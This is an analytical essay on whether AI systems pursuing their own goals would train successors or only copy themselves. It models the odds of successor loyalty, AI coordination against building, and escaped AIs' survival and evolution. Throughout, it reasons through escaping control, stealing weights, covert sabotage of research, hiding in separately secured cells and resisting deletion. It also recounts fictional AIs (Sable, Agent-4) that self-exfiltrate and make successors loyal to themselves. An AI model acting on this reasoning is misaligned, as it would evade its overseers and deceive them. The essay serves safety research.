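In Salib's argument, an AI waits to train a successor until it has solved alignment. But an AI that wants to achieve its goals has reason to train a successor if doing so improves its odds, even if success isn't certain. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the choice.

Suppose an AI that only copies itself achieves its goal with probability $p_0$. If it trains a successor instead, the successor shares its goals with probability $a$, and a successor that shares them succeeds with probability $p_1$. A successor with other goals is worth nothing to its maker. Training then succeeds with probability $a\,p_1$, so it pays when

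$$a > \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

| Chance of success by copying alone | Chance of success with a faithful successor | How likely the successor must be to share the goals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 78% |

The better an AI's chances of success by copying itself, the less reason it has to gamble on a successor. If copying is unlikely to succeed, the AI should train a successor even if that successor will probably be disloyal. If copying has a 40 percent chance of success and a faithful successor would have an 80 percent chance, the AI should train a successor only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be faithful. Waiting until loyalty is nearly certain, as Salib's AI does, makes sense only if the AI can do almost as well without a successor or loses little by waiting.

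The bar for training a successor may rise as an AI gets better at meeting it. KvmanThinking (2025), in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, suggests that an AI able to improve itself without losing its values might already be capable enough to take over the world without the improvement. In the calculation, $a$ and $p_0$ would rise together.

Time pressure can also favor training a successor. If people or rival systems get stronger and $p_0$ falls from 40 to 10 percent, while $p_1$ stays at 80 percent, the required chance of loyalty falls from 50 to 12.5 percent. An AI that expects its developer to delete it next week would train a successor even if loyalty were very unlikely. But delay also gives the AI's copies time to work on alignment. Suppose a year of research would raise $a$ from 30 to 60 percent, while the lost time would lower $p_1$ from 80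 to 60 percent. Training now would succeed 24 percent of the time and training in a year 36 percent, so an AI that could survive the year should wait.

Goals can also overlap. Suppose a successor that doesn't fully share its maker's goals still produces a fraction $s$ of the value that a faithful one would. Training is then worth $p_1\left[a + (1-a)s\right]$, and it pays when

$$a > \frac{p_0/p_1 - s}{1 - s}$$

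With $p_0/p_1$ at one half and $s$ at 0.2, the required probability that the successor shares the AI's goals drops from 50 to 37.5 percent. If $s$ is more than one half, training is the better choice even if the successor is certain to have somewhat different goals. An AI that wants to bend metal would be in this position if its successor spent most of its effort on bending and the rest on casting. But $s$ is negative if the successor would do things its maker considers worse than failure. At $s = -0.25$, the required probability rises to 60 percent.

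An AI that can confine a successor while testing it has a better option than either route alone. Suppose $a$ is 30 percent, $p_0$ is 40 percent and $p_1$ is 80 percent. Training without a test succeeds 24 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for copying. Suppose also that a test passes every loyal successor and one in five disloyal ones. The AI trains a successor, releases it if it passes, and otherwise deletes it and goes back to copying. This succeeds about 46 percent of the time, because a successor that passes has a 68 percent chance of being loyal, and the AI loses only the training effort if the successor fails. The advantage disappears if the successor can escape or recognise the test.

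The AI could also train successors in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that the first AIs able to build a successor might make one only slightly more capable than themselves, which they could still trust, perhaps after inventing tools to interpret its thinking. Each small step should be safer than a large one, but the risks accumulate. If one large step preserves the AI's goals 40 percent of the time, ten independent small steps do better only if each preserves them more than about 91 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, all ten succeed 60 percent of the time, and at 90 percent, only 35 percent of the time.

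Before Salib, the economist Joshua Gans formally modelled the incentives for self-improvement in a manuscript called *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. Salib says it is the only earlier academic paper to do so, but disputes two of its assumptions: that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower models that specialise in gaining power, and that the AI could not solve the alignment problem. In the calculation above, the second assumption puts $a$ close to zero, which leaves almost no reason to train a successor. Salib allows for an AI that eventually solves alignment, so the pause he predicts may end.

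### Safer ways to improve

When Salib posted a short version of his argument online, several commenters objected that an AI could become much more powerful without putting a successor in charge. It could learn more about the world, run more copies, build better processors, or train narrow systems for particular jobs. One commenter imagined being an uploaded human brain. He would happily accept faster hardware, then perhaps a built-in calculator or search engine, but would alter the core of his thinking only after gaining experience from smaller changes.

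Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but replied that they are also less likely to transform an AI's capabilities and are not the changes people usually have in mind when they worry about AI. Experiments with groups of agents give his reply some support. Shared notes and tools helped, but Carlini's compiler project still seemed to stop near the limits of its model. Even modest improvements affect the choice, though, because they raise $p_0$. If tools and extra copies had already raised an AI's $p_0$ from 10 to 40 percent, it would need a much more trustworthy successor to justify the risk.

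Salib treats faster hardware separately, as a limited, fairly low-risk improvement. He thinks the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. A system that can rent better chips wouldn't need one, though. Salib also warns that a large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities, citing Bostrom's example of a human brain emulation that finds the outside world unbearably slow to deal with. This worry seems small for a language model, because faster chips leave its weights unchanged. Its contexts might change, for instance because it spent more of its time waiting for people to reply, but that is a much milder risk than training.

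Narrow helpers are safer for the AI that builds them if they can do only their own job and have no use for power outside it. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold gives the AI a new skill without becoming a rival. The helpers in Gans's model are also narrow, but they specialise in gaining power, the skill that would make them most dangerous to the AI.

More copies bring the problems of rivalry and drift described earlier. One commenter proposed limiting these by deleting each copy when it finishes its task or after a short time, and by forbidding copies to make further copies. The original would then control how many copies there were and how long their contexts grew. But each new copy would have to start again from written notes.

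Another commenter suggested that an AI could change itself a little at a time, check each change, and restore a backup if its goals had shifted. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had shifted would not want to restore the backup, since it would want to protect its new goals. This objection is good if the AI overwrites its only running instance. It is weaker if the original keeps running and controls the backup, because the original still has the old goals and can decide whether to reject the altered version.

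A commenter on Ladish's post, *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, expects AIs to choose slower methods, such as learning and acquiring hardware, over creating new versions of themselves, so their capabilities would grow more gradually. Ladish also considered whether an AI that feared losing its goals could trade with people for help with alignment. He thought this was very unlikely to work, because the AI might get what it wanted long before people got what they wanted, and neither side could easily trust the other.

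### Would an AI mind if its goals changed?

Omohundro argued that an AI that wants to keep its goals would copy itself instead of training a successor, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. KvmanThinking defends this view and expects it to hold for almost any goal an AI would learn in training.

In the discussion of that post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why we should be confident that systems able to improve themselves will have goals they strongly want to preserve. Charlie Steiner added that a language model can seem to have different values in different contexts. He first argued that an agent whose preferences depend on context would have no general reason to preserve them, but withdrew this because even odd preferences usually give an agent some reason to protect them. He still thought Hatfield-Dodds's question stood, since neither people nor language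 models behave as if they were built around one fixed set of preferences.

Experiments on current models support this doubt. Besides the drift described earlier, the untrained models in Hao and Ho's tests slightly preferred an unrelated replacement to an identical one, whereas an agent guarding its goals should prefer the identical one. Answers to hypothetical questions are a weak guide to how a much more capable agent would act, but these answers give no sign that today's models prefer to preserve their goals by default.

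Ladish expected that agents with drifting goals would tend to move towards stable goals, and that very capable agents would mostly want stability once they thought about it. He was unsure when this would happen. In the comments he said that some AIs might not care, since people differ a great deal in how they feel about having their desires altered. An AI that reached stable goals only after becoming very capable might already have trained several successors without worrying about their goals.

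People could also make this choice for the AI. Another commenter on KvmanThinking's post, faul_sname, described an agent that a company tells to speed up code for AI chips. The agent will reorder operations and write tests, but is very unlikely to investigate whether the code will help train a competitor and then sabotage it. A third commenter, Josh Snider, expects developers to make AIs improve themselves as soon as they can. On this view, the route an AI would prefer doesn't matter much, because people will choose for it.

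An AI can obey an instruction to train a successor without acting against its own goals. If it mainly wants to follow its users' instructions, training the successor serves that goal, and it loses little if the successor also follows instructions. The conflict Salib describes is strongest for an AI with aims of its own that its developers don't share. Such an AI might still comply, because openly refusing would reveal those aims and lead the developers to retrain or delete it.

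### Sable and Agent-4

Two fictional scenarios give different answers to this question. One features Sable, the AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the company Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on mathematical problems. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it repeats certain thoughts as it solves the problems so that training will make them more common in future versions. Galvanic will train Sable whether or not Sable wants it to, but Sable can influence how the training changes it.

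After its release to customers, Sable steals its own weights and obtains 2,000 chips outside the company's control. It considers improving itself, but it recognises that training would alter its goals and it isn't yet intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand, so it relies on many instances instead. When Galvanic is about to release a smaller, distilled model called Sable-mini, Sable overwrites that model's weights with ones it has designed. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the book, adds that Sable experiments with versions of itself that are smarter in one field but follow orders, and builds one for biomedicine.

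Sable doesn't understand its own thinking well enough to write a better version of itself with the same preferences until three years after it first emerged. This is close to the order Salib considers most likely, in which an AI sees the risk early and learns to align a successor last. However, the delay doesn't make humans safer. Sable uses the biomedical model to design a virus, and a tenth of the world's population dies within six months of the outbreak, long before Sable makes itself smarter. Because Sable can achieve so much with copies and narrow helpers, it has little reason to risk creating a successor.

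Yudkowsky and Soares chose the slow pace partly so that readers could follow the events, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* on the book's website. They consider it entirely plausible that Sable would easily have reached superintelligence if Galvanic had simply told it to improve itself as much as possible. AI in Context's 40-minute video version instead has Sable run as many separate copies and fine-tune its own weights, partly because this is closer to how current models work.

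In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, the company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The copies speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, but the group tries to preserve itself and gain influence.

Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, as long as it seems loyal. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's written specification. It can do much of the research openly, because the same methods would serve either purpose. A footnote in the scenario lists reasons an AI might escape anyway, including that aligning a successor could prove difficult. This agrees with the calculation above, where a low $a$ makes copying more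 attractive.

Agent-4 then finds that it can't say exactly what its goals are, because it has a confusing mixture of drives and can't tell which ones it would endorse on reflection. So it builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, rather than trying to pass on its own goals, and leaves the details for later.

This cleverly avoids the need for Agent-4 to read its own goals, but training the successor could still go wrong. A successor rewarded for protecting Agent-4 might learn to keep it running without letting it grow or pursue anything it cares about. Agent-4 would also have to trust a more capable system to keep serving it.

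In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen thinks Agent-4 would be much more reluctant to build its successor, Agent-5, than it is in the story. He expects it to hold back its best capabilities work, look for faults in Agent-5, propose more alignment research, and wait as long as competitors allow. He intuitively estimates a 7.4 percent chance that Agent-4 could align its successor well enough in the month the story gives it, and a 21.3 percent chance that it would believe it had. If it did not believe so, he estimates a 58.2 percent chance that its sabotage would delay Agent-5 by at least three months.

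The first two estimates imply that when Agent-4 thought it had succeeded, it would be wrong about two thirds of the time, even if it recognised every real success. An AI chooses using its own estimate of $a$, so an overconfident AI could train a disloyal successor while trying hard not to.

Sable and Agent-4 also have different alternatives to training a successor. Sable has its own chips and can pursue its plans for years without one. Agent-4 runs on chips belonging to its developer, OpenBrain, whose safety team wants to shelve it and have an older model design the replacement. A Chinese competitor is also only two months behind. Agent-4 would have a much smaller chance of getting what it wants if it refused to build Agent-5, so accepting a risk that Sable avoids makes sense.

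### How do current models treat a successor?

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question, based on *AI 2027*, that asks a model to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In the misaligned option, the model secretly makes its successor loyal to its own values while evaluators believe the successor follows the official specification. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote this question and many others based on popular writing about AI safety.

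A hypothetical question about a successor is an easy way to learn a model's stated preference. However, the model doesn't actually train anything or lose anything by answering, and it may recognise the plot. A total score over many questions would also mix this choice with unrelated kinds of misbehaviour. Because the scenario assumes there will be a successor, the answer can't show whether the model would rather copy itself.

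Anthropic has tested behaviour more directly by placing models as agents in a fictional alignment project at an AI company. The test looks for covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work instead of refusing or raising a concern. This resembles what Gatlen expects of Agent-4. But a model could sabotage such a project for reasons other than protecting its own goals, such as disagreeing with the project's methods or wanting to protect another model. To find out whether it was protecting its own goals, researchers would have to vary how closely the new model's goals matched them.

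Experiments in which models actually trained other models suggest that they will comply. Claude Sonnet 5 had little reason to resist helping to align the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because the audit rewarded much the same behavior that Anthropic tries to train into Sonnet. Claude came closer to a conflict of goals when it worked on making a small research model misaligned. But that model was far weaker than Claude and could not have become a rival, so Claude did not have the reason to refuse that Salib describes.

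## Do systems that only copy themselves fall behind those that train?

A system that only copies itself keeps the ability it started with, while AI developers go on training better models. Its copies would have to compete with those models for paid work and break into machines that those models help defend. They would probably fall behind unless developers slowed down or the system found a cheap way to get better weights. Even if they fell behind, they could survive for a long time.

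### The race against AI developers

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that people were neglecting the danger of AI that spreads and adapts without human help. Much depends on whether each copy of such an AI can earn more than the rent on its chips, since the surplus can fund more copies. If each copy earns 10 percent more than its rent, and the system rents more chips with the surplus every month, the number of copies doubles in a little over seven months. A system whose copies earn less than their rent shrinks until it disappears.

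Segerie expected the growth to level off, but thought such an AI could become like an endemic virus, because it would need to survive in only one place to spread again. He gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown would start a gradual, irreversible loss of human control.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed in a reply to the post, arguing that an escaped AI would have to keep evading people trying to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less computation. Ngo thought a superintelligence could do all this, but not a model of roughly human ability. He worried more about the millions of models that people would be deliberately deploying at the same time, some of them to do AI research.

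Suppose a developer has 1,000 times as much effective compute as an escaped system, counting both chips and the efficiency of its methods, and both grow their effective compute tenfold a year. The escaped system can train today what the developer could train three years ago. It stays three years behind if it keeps training new models, but falls another year behind every year if it only copies itself.

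Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, agreed that this was a problem for escaped AIs, but thought they would need only moderate skill at training successors to be worrying. His main concern was that people might want to slow AI development. In the example, a developer that stopped would lose its lead in three years. Ngo answered that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also restrict escaped AIs. Greenblatt suspected that restricting them would be harder, and suggested that powerful escaped AIs might make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work.

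A third commenter, Hjalmar Wijk, argued that AIs of about human level could be hard to shut down even if they were unable to take over. They could buy chips through intermediaries or fake start-ups, and split into dozens or hundreds of separately secured cells so that finding one would not expose the rest. Another commenter had rented three servers the week before, each with eight H100 chips, without any identity check.

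Wijk also estimated whether a very large model could run on scattered servers. He imagined a model with ten trillion parameters, a quarter of them used for each token, spread over 20 servers with eight chips each. About 32 kilobytes per token would pass between servers, so a link carrying one gigabyte a second could handle at most 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, the chips would use 20 to 25 percent of their computing capacity. That is tolerable, but a slower or less reliable link could make the model impractical.

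Wijk did not claim that such AIs could get even 5 percent of the world's chips. Ngo pointed out that a larger workforce is easier to detect, and payments for computing power are easier to stop than the crimes that might fund them. A system can therefore hide by staying small, but then it loses most of the benefit of having many copies.

Some premises have changed since 2024. When Segerie wrote, GPT-4 could do only a few of the dozen or so tasks that evaluators associated with autonomous replication, and not reliably. Two years later, agents in Palisade's experiment broke into prepared machines and installed working replicas on them. Developers have also sped up. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace, an escaped system that improved at the earlier pace would keep falling further behind.

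The spread of strong open-weight models weakens Ngo's argument more. He assumed that an escaped AI would have to improve itself, but it could switch to a better model that someone else had trained. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so a system that kept switching to the newest would stay about that far behind. This wouldn't work for a system trying to preserve the goals in its own weights, or for any system if a slowdown also stopped new open releases.

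A system that pays for its chips and never updates its weights may eventually fail to cover its rent. If each copy starts out earning three times its rent, and competition from better models halves the price of its work every year, it will no longer cover the rent after about 19 months. Using stolen chips would remove this limit, but the copies would then depend on finding machines with unpatched security flaws, and stronger models can help owners find those flaws first.

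### If 99 AIs refuse and one builds

An AI that refuses to train a successor can still lose to a successor that another AI trains. Commenting on KvmanThinking's post in November 2025, faul_sname argued that if 99 of 100 AI agents refuse to build a successor because it might not serve their goals, the hundredth will build one. On this argument, the hundredth agent either doesn't care whether the successor shares its goals or wrongly believes that it will.

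KvmanThinking objected that an AI purposeful enough to improve itself would almost always care. faul_sname gave the counterexample of an ordinary agent, a language model that runs in a loop and does what its user asks. People were already telling such agents to earn money, start a second copy and give it the same instructions. The agents weren't reliable enough to do it, but faul_sname guessed that at least one would be by the end of 2026. Such an agent would train a successor simply because someone asked it to.

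Mistaken beliefs could have the same result even if every AI cares about its goals. Suppose a successor has a 20 percent chance of sharing its maker's goals, and training one is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40 percent. A hundred AIs estimate the chance independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Each AI has only a 2.3 percent chance of estimating above 40 percent, but the chance that at least one does is 90 percent. The AI that goes ahead is the one that overestimates the chance the most.

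Exact copies would share many of these errors, so a hundred copies are less likely than a hundred different models to include just one that is too optimistic. But if their shared estimate is too high, most of them may build. A single builder would also need resources to overtake the other 99. An agent with one rented server could do little, while an agent working for a large developer could use that company's chips.

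### Could AIs agree not to build?

Salib argues that AIs could solve this problem better than people can. Even if each AI wanted to avoid building a successor, fear that the others would build one might start an arms race. He thinks AIs could avoid the race by showing each other their code or, if they are exact copies, by inferring each other's plans from their own. There might also be very few AIs at first, which could make it easier to coordinate.

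How hard this is depends on which game the AIs are playing. Salib notes that AI development may be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The invented payoffs below, for the first of two AIs, illustrate the difference.

| What the two AIs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse to build | 3 | 4 |
| The first builds, the second refuses | 4 | 3 |
| The first refuses, the second builds | 0 | 0 |
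| Both build | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each AI does better by building, whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, an AI does best by refusing if it is confident enough that the other will refuse. If $q$ is the probability that the other refuses, refusing pays when

$$4q > 3q + 2(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must exceed two thirds. The condition gets harder to meet as the group grows, if one builder is enough to spoil the agreement. With four others deciding independently, each must be at least 90.4 percent likely to refuse. With 99 others, each must be at least 99.6 percent likely to. Salib's point about small numbers is therefore sound, but several companies' agents can already fine-tune small models, and each company can run many instances.

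Two AIs that can read each other's code could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both run the same program, which builds unless the other AI's program is identical to its own. Neither AI builds, and neither can gain by changing its program, because the other would then build.

Comparing two files is easy, but it works only for exact copies. AIs with different weights would have to understand each other's code well enough to predict what it would do, which Salib concedes may be a hard problem. Even exact copies would need to show each other their prompts and memories, and prove that nobody could replace the program later.

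An exact copy could also reason that the other copies will probably act as it does. But their contexts may differ, and in the public goods games described earlier, telling models that they were playing against themselves didn't reliably make them cooperate. These methods are also least useful between different developers' models, where competition is strongest.

Salib acknowledges that people can keep building new models too, but suggests that AIs might stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results that mislead researchers. The AIs would have an extra motive, since people tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. But the sabotage would have to be sustained and kept secret at many companies, which is much harder than refusing to build. A developer that noticed could retrain the model or replace it with a more obedient one, which would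 select for the one AI in a hundred that builds.

### Why exact copies cannot evolve

If a replicating system spread widely, natural selection might improve it without any deliberate training. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of a trait $z$ from one generation to the next:

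$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $w$ is the number of offspring an individual leaves, $\bar w$ is the average of $w$, and $\Delta z$ is the difference in $z$ between an individual's offspring and the individual itself. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes between parent and offspring. In a population of exact copies, any trait that depends only on the weights has the same value in every individual, so both terms are zero. After people delete a million copies, the survivors' weights make them no better at avoiding deletion than the first copy was.

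Several replicating systems with different weights could compete, but selection would only change how common each one is. If one type starts as 1 percent of the total and grows by 20 percent a week while the rest grow by 10 percent, it makes up half of the total after about a year. Once it has replaced the others, there are no differences in weights left for selection to act on.

Selection could also act on what copies write down. A copy that found a better way to hide could pass its notes to the copies it makes, and copies with the most useful notes would spread fastest. The system could then adapt without changing its weights, though only in ways that better instructions and tools allow.

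### What happened when language models evolved

Hintze tested what happens when offspring do vary. In his first experiments, each model passed on a genome, the program that trains its child. The simplest was 1,791 bytes long. In each of three generations, Hintze sampled 20 offspring, of which 14 or 15 were exact copies. The others all had fatal errors, because almost any change breaks a program. One error made a child save its model under the wrong name. Errors in comments, which the computer ignores, did no harm and passed to later generations.

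He then designed a deliberately poor copier with 48 extra lines that set such things as the network's width and how fast it learned. An error in one of these lines could make the model slightly better or worse without breaking it. Only about 5.5 percent of the first model's offspring were exact copies. A hundred models each received the same computing budget $B$, spent $C$ of it on their own training, and paid $R$ for each offspring. The number of offspring was

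$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{B-C}{R} \right\rfloor$$

with the result rounded down. The budget was 40 trillion operations, the first model's training took 15.6 trillion, and each offspring cost one trillion, so it had 24 offspring. A hundred offspring, drawn at random from the whole population's, formed the next generation.

Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent. Two mutations caused the rise. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings at once. One mutation widened the network and the other made it learn faster. The population nearly died out first, with only 7 to 12 working models out of 100 in generations one to three. In an earlier experiment, Hintze had selected models only for using few resources in training. A mutant that hardly trained at all took 99 of the 100 parent places, and the population died out in the next generation because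 the mutant's offspring could not reproduce.

Another lineage learned to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, which its first model could not do. Its genome included 64 letters that controlled its moves, and its trainer varied about four of them in each child while mostly leaving the rest of the genome alone. Hintze continued each generation from one of the best-scoring children. The score rose from 47.5 to 100 percent in 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one chip. The lineage could adapt because its mutations rarely damaged the program it needed to reproduce.

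Mutating the weights directly worked much less well. In this experiment, a network of 10,761 weights generated the program that copied and mutated those weights. The program also contained the letters that controlled play in the block game, and models that played better left more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each child had an average of about one changed weight.

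The first model handled half of the blocks correctly, and the average for working models rose to only 57 to 60 percent at every mutation rate. The number of working models fell as harmful mutations accumulated, and most populations at the highest rate died out. But 12 populations at that rate survived by switching mutation off. In each, nearly every working model had a comment sign in the line that changed the weights, so the computer ignored the rest of the line and made exact copies. When Hintze stopped children identical to their parents from reproducing, all 80 further populations died out.

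### Why selection favours faithful copying

Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so a parent that makes fewer of them leaves more working offspring. Suppose mutation ruins one in ten offspring. A parent that copies exactly then leaves 11 percent more working offspring than one that mutates, and if nothing else differs, its type grows from 1 to 99 percent of the population in about 87 generations. A useful mutation might eventually make up for all the failures, but selection acts only on the offspring that exist now.

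Hintze explains that living things can't reduce their mutation rate to zero, because errors happen by chance and more accurate copying takes more resources. An AI system can copy its weight file without any mutations, so it may lose the variation it needs to evolve, even if it started with some.

His experiment probably overstates how fragile a large model would be. His tiny networks had to write out a program of about 2,000 bytes, so a small change in the weights could break it. A large model could use ordinary copying software, and could still run it after small changes to its weights. But randomly changing billions of weights would be a very inefficient way to find improvements.

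Copy-and-fine-tune, which Hintze described but did not test, might avoid this problem. The copying software stays the same, and the changes come from training on text or rewards chosen for a purpose. Hintze knew of no project that inherits, varies and selects the training text.

Selection could still favour lineages that skip the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds 10 percent to the cost of a copy and ruins one copy in 20, the remaining copies must reproduce about 16 percent faster to make up for it. Blind selection would eliminate fine-tuning that took several generations to produce a benefit. An AI that could plan ahead might accept the early losses, as a company does when it invests in research.

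### Does selection make AIs selfish?

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour AIs that spread themselves at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, he compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will sometimes beat the first, and companies under pressure will adopt it. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

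He also expects AIs to favour each other over people. Biologists explain help between relatives with Hamilton's rule, by which selection favours helping when

$$rb > c$$

where $r$ is how closely related the two are, $b$ is the benefit to the one who receives help and $c$ is the cost to the helper. Exact copies have an $r$ of 1, so selection would favour any help that benefits the recipient more than it costs the helper. AIs with different weights may be much less closely related, so the rule doesn't imply that all AIs would side together against people. It could also break down within a family if copies started to train separately. A fine-tuned copy that took the others' chips and made more copies of itself would spread through the family much as a cancer spreads through a body.

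Hendrycks lists perfect copying as one reason AIs will evolve quickly. Hintze's results suggest that perfect copying helps a successful AI spread but stops its weights from evolving. However, Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on AIs copying themselves. Companies already vary their models, imitate successful ones, and reuse their methods and data, so selection can act on AI products without self-copying.

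In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced many obedient animals because people stop aggressive dogs from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that apply only to blind selection in the wild. Developers decide which AIs to copy and sell, and competition between companies can reward safety, as it has in aviation.

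One objection is that an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. They also stress that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be lethal.

This criticism is much weaker for a system that copies itself without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that "go feral" in this way and compete for resources could be very dangerous if they also vary. They regard copying without variation, as in most computer viruses, as only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says the other main reason to expect power-seeking AI, that power helps with almost any goal, rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

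Evolution may also be too slow to matter much. Ngo called the argument from natural selection fairly weak, and Segerie agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. But Segerie expected open-source developers to do much of the designing, by looking for ways to compress, distil and run useful agents on cheaper machines. A replicating system could adopt their improvements without evolving any of its own.

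Boudry and Friederich point out that an intelligent system could also direct its own evolution. Like a dog breeder, it could test fine-tuned copies of itself and keep the best. It could select for loyalty as well as ability, but traits it didn't test might drift. Copying errors caused such drift in one of Hintze's lineages, which carried 100 facts that had no effect on which models reproduced. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the lineage could answer only 84 of the original 100 questions.
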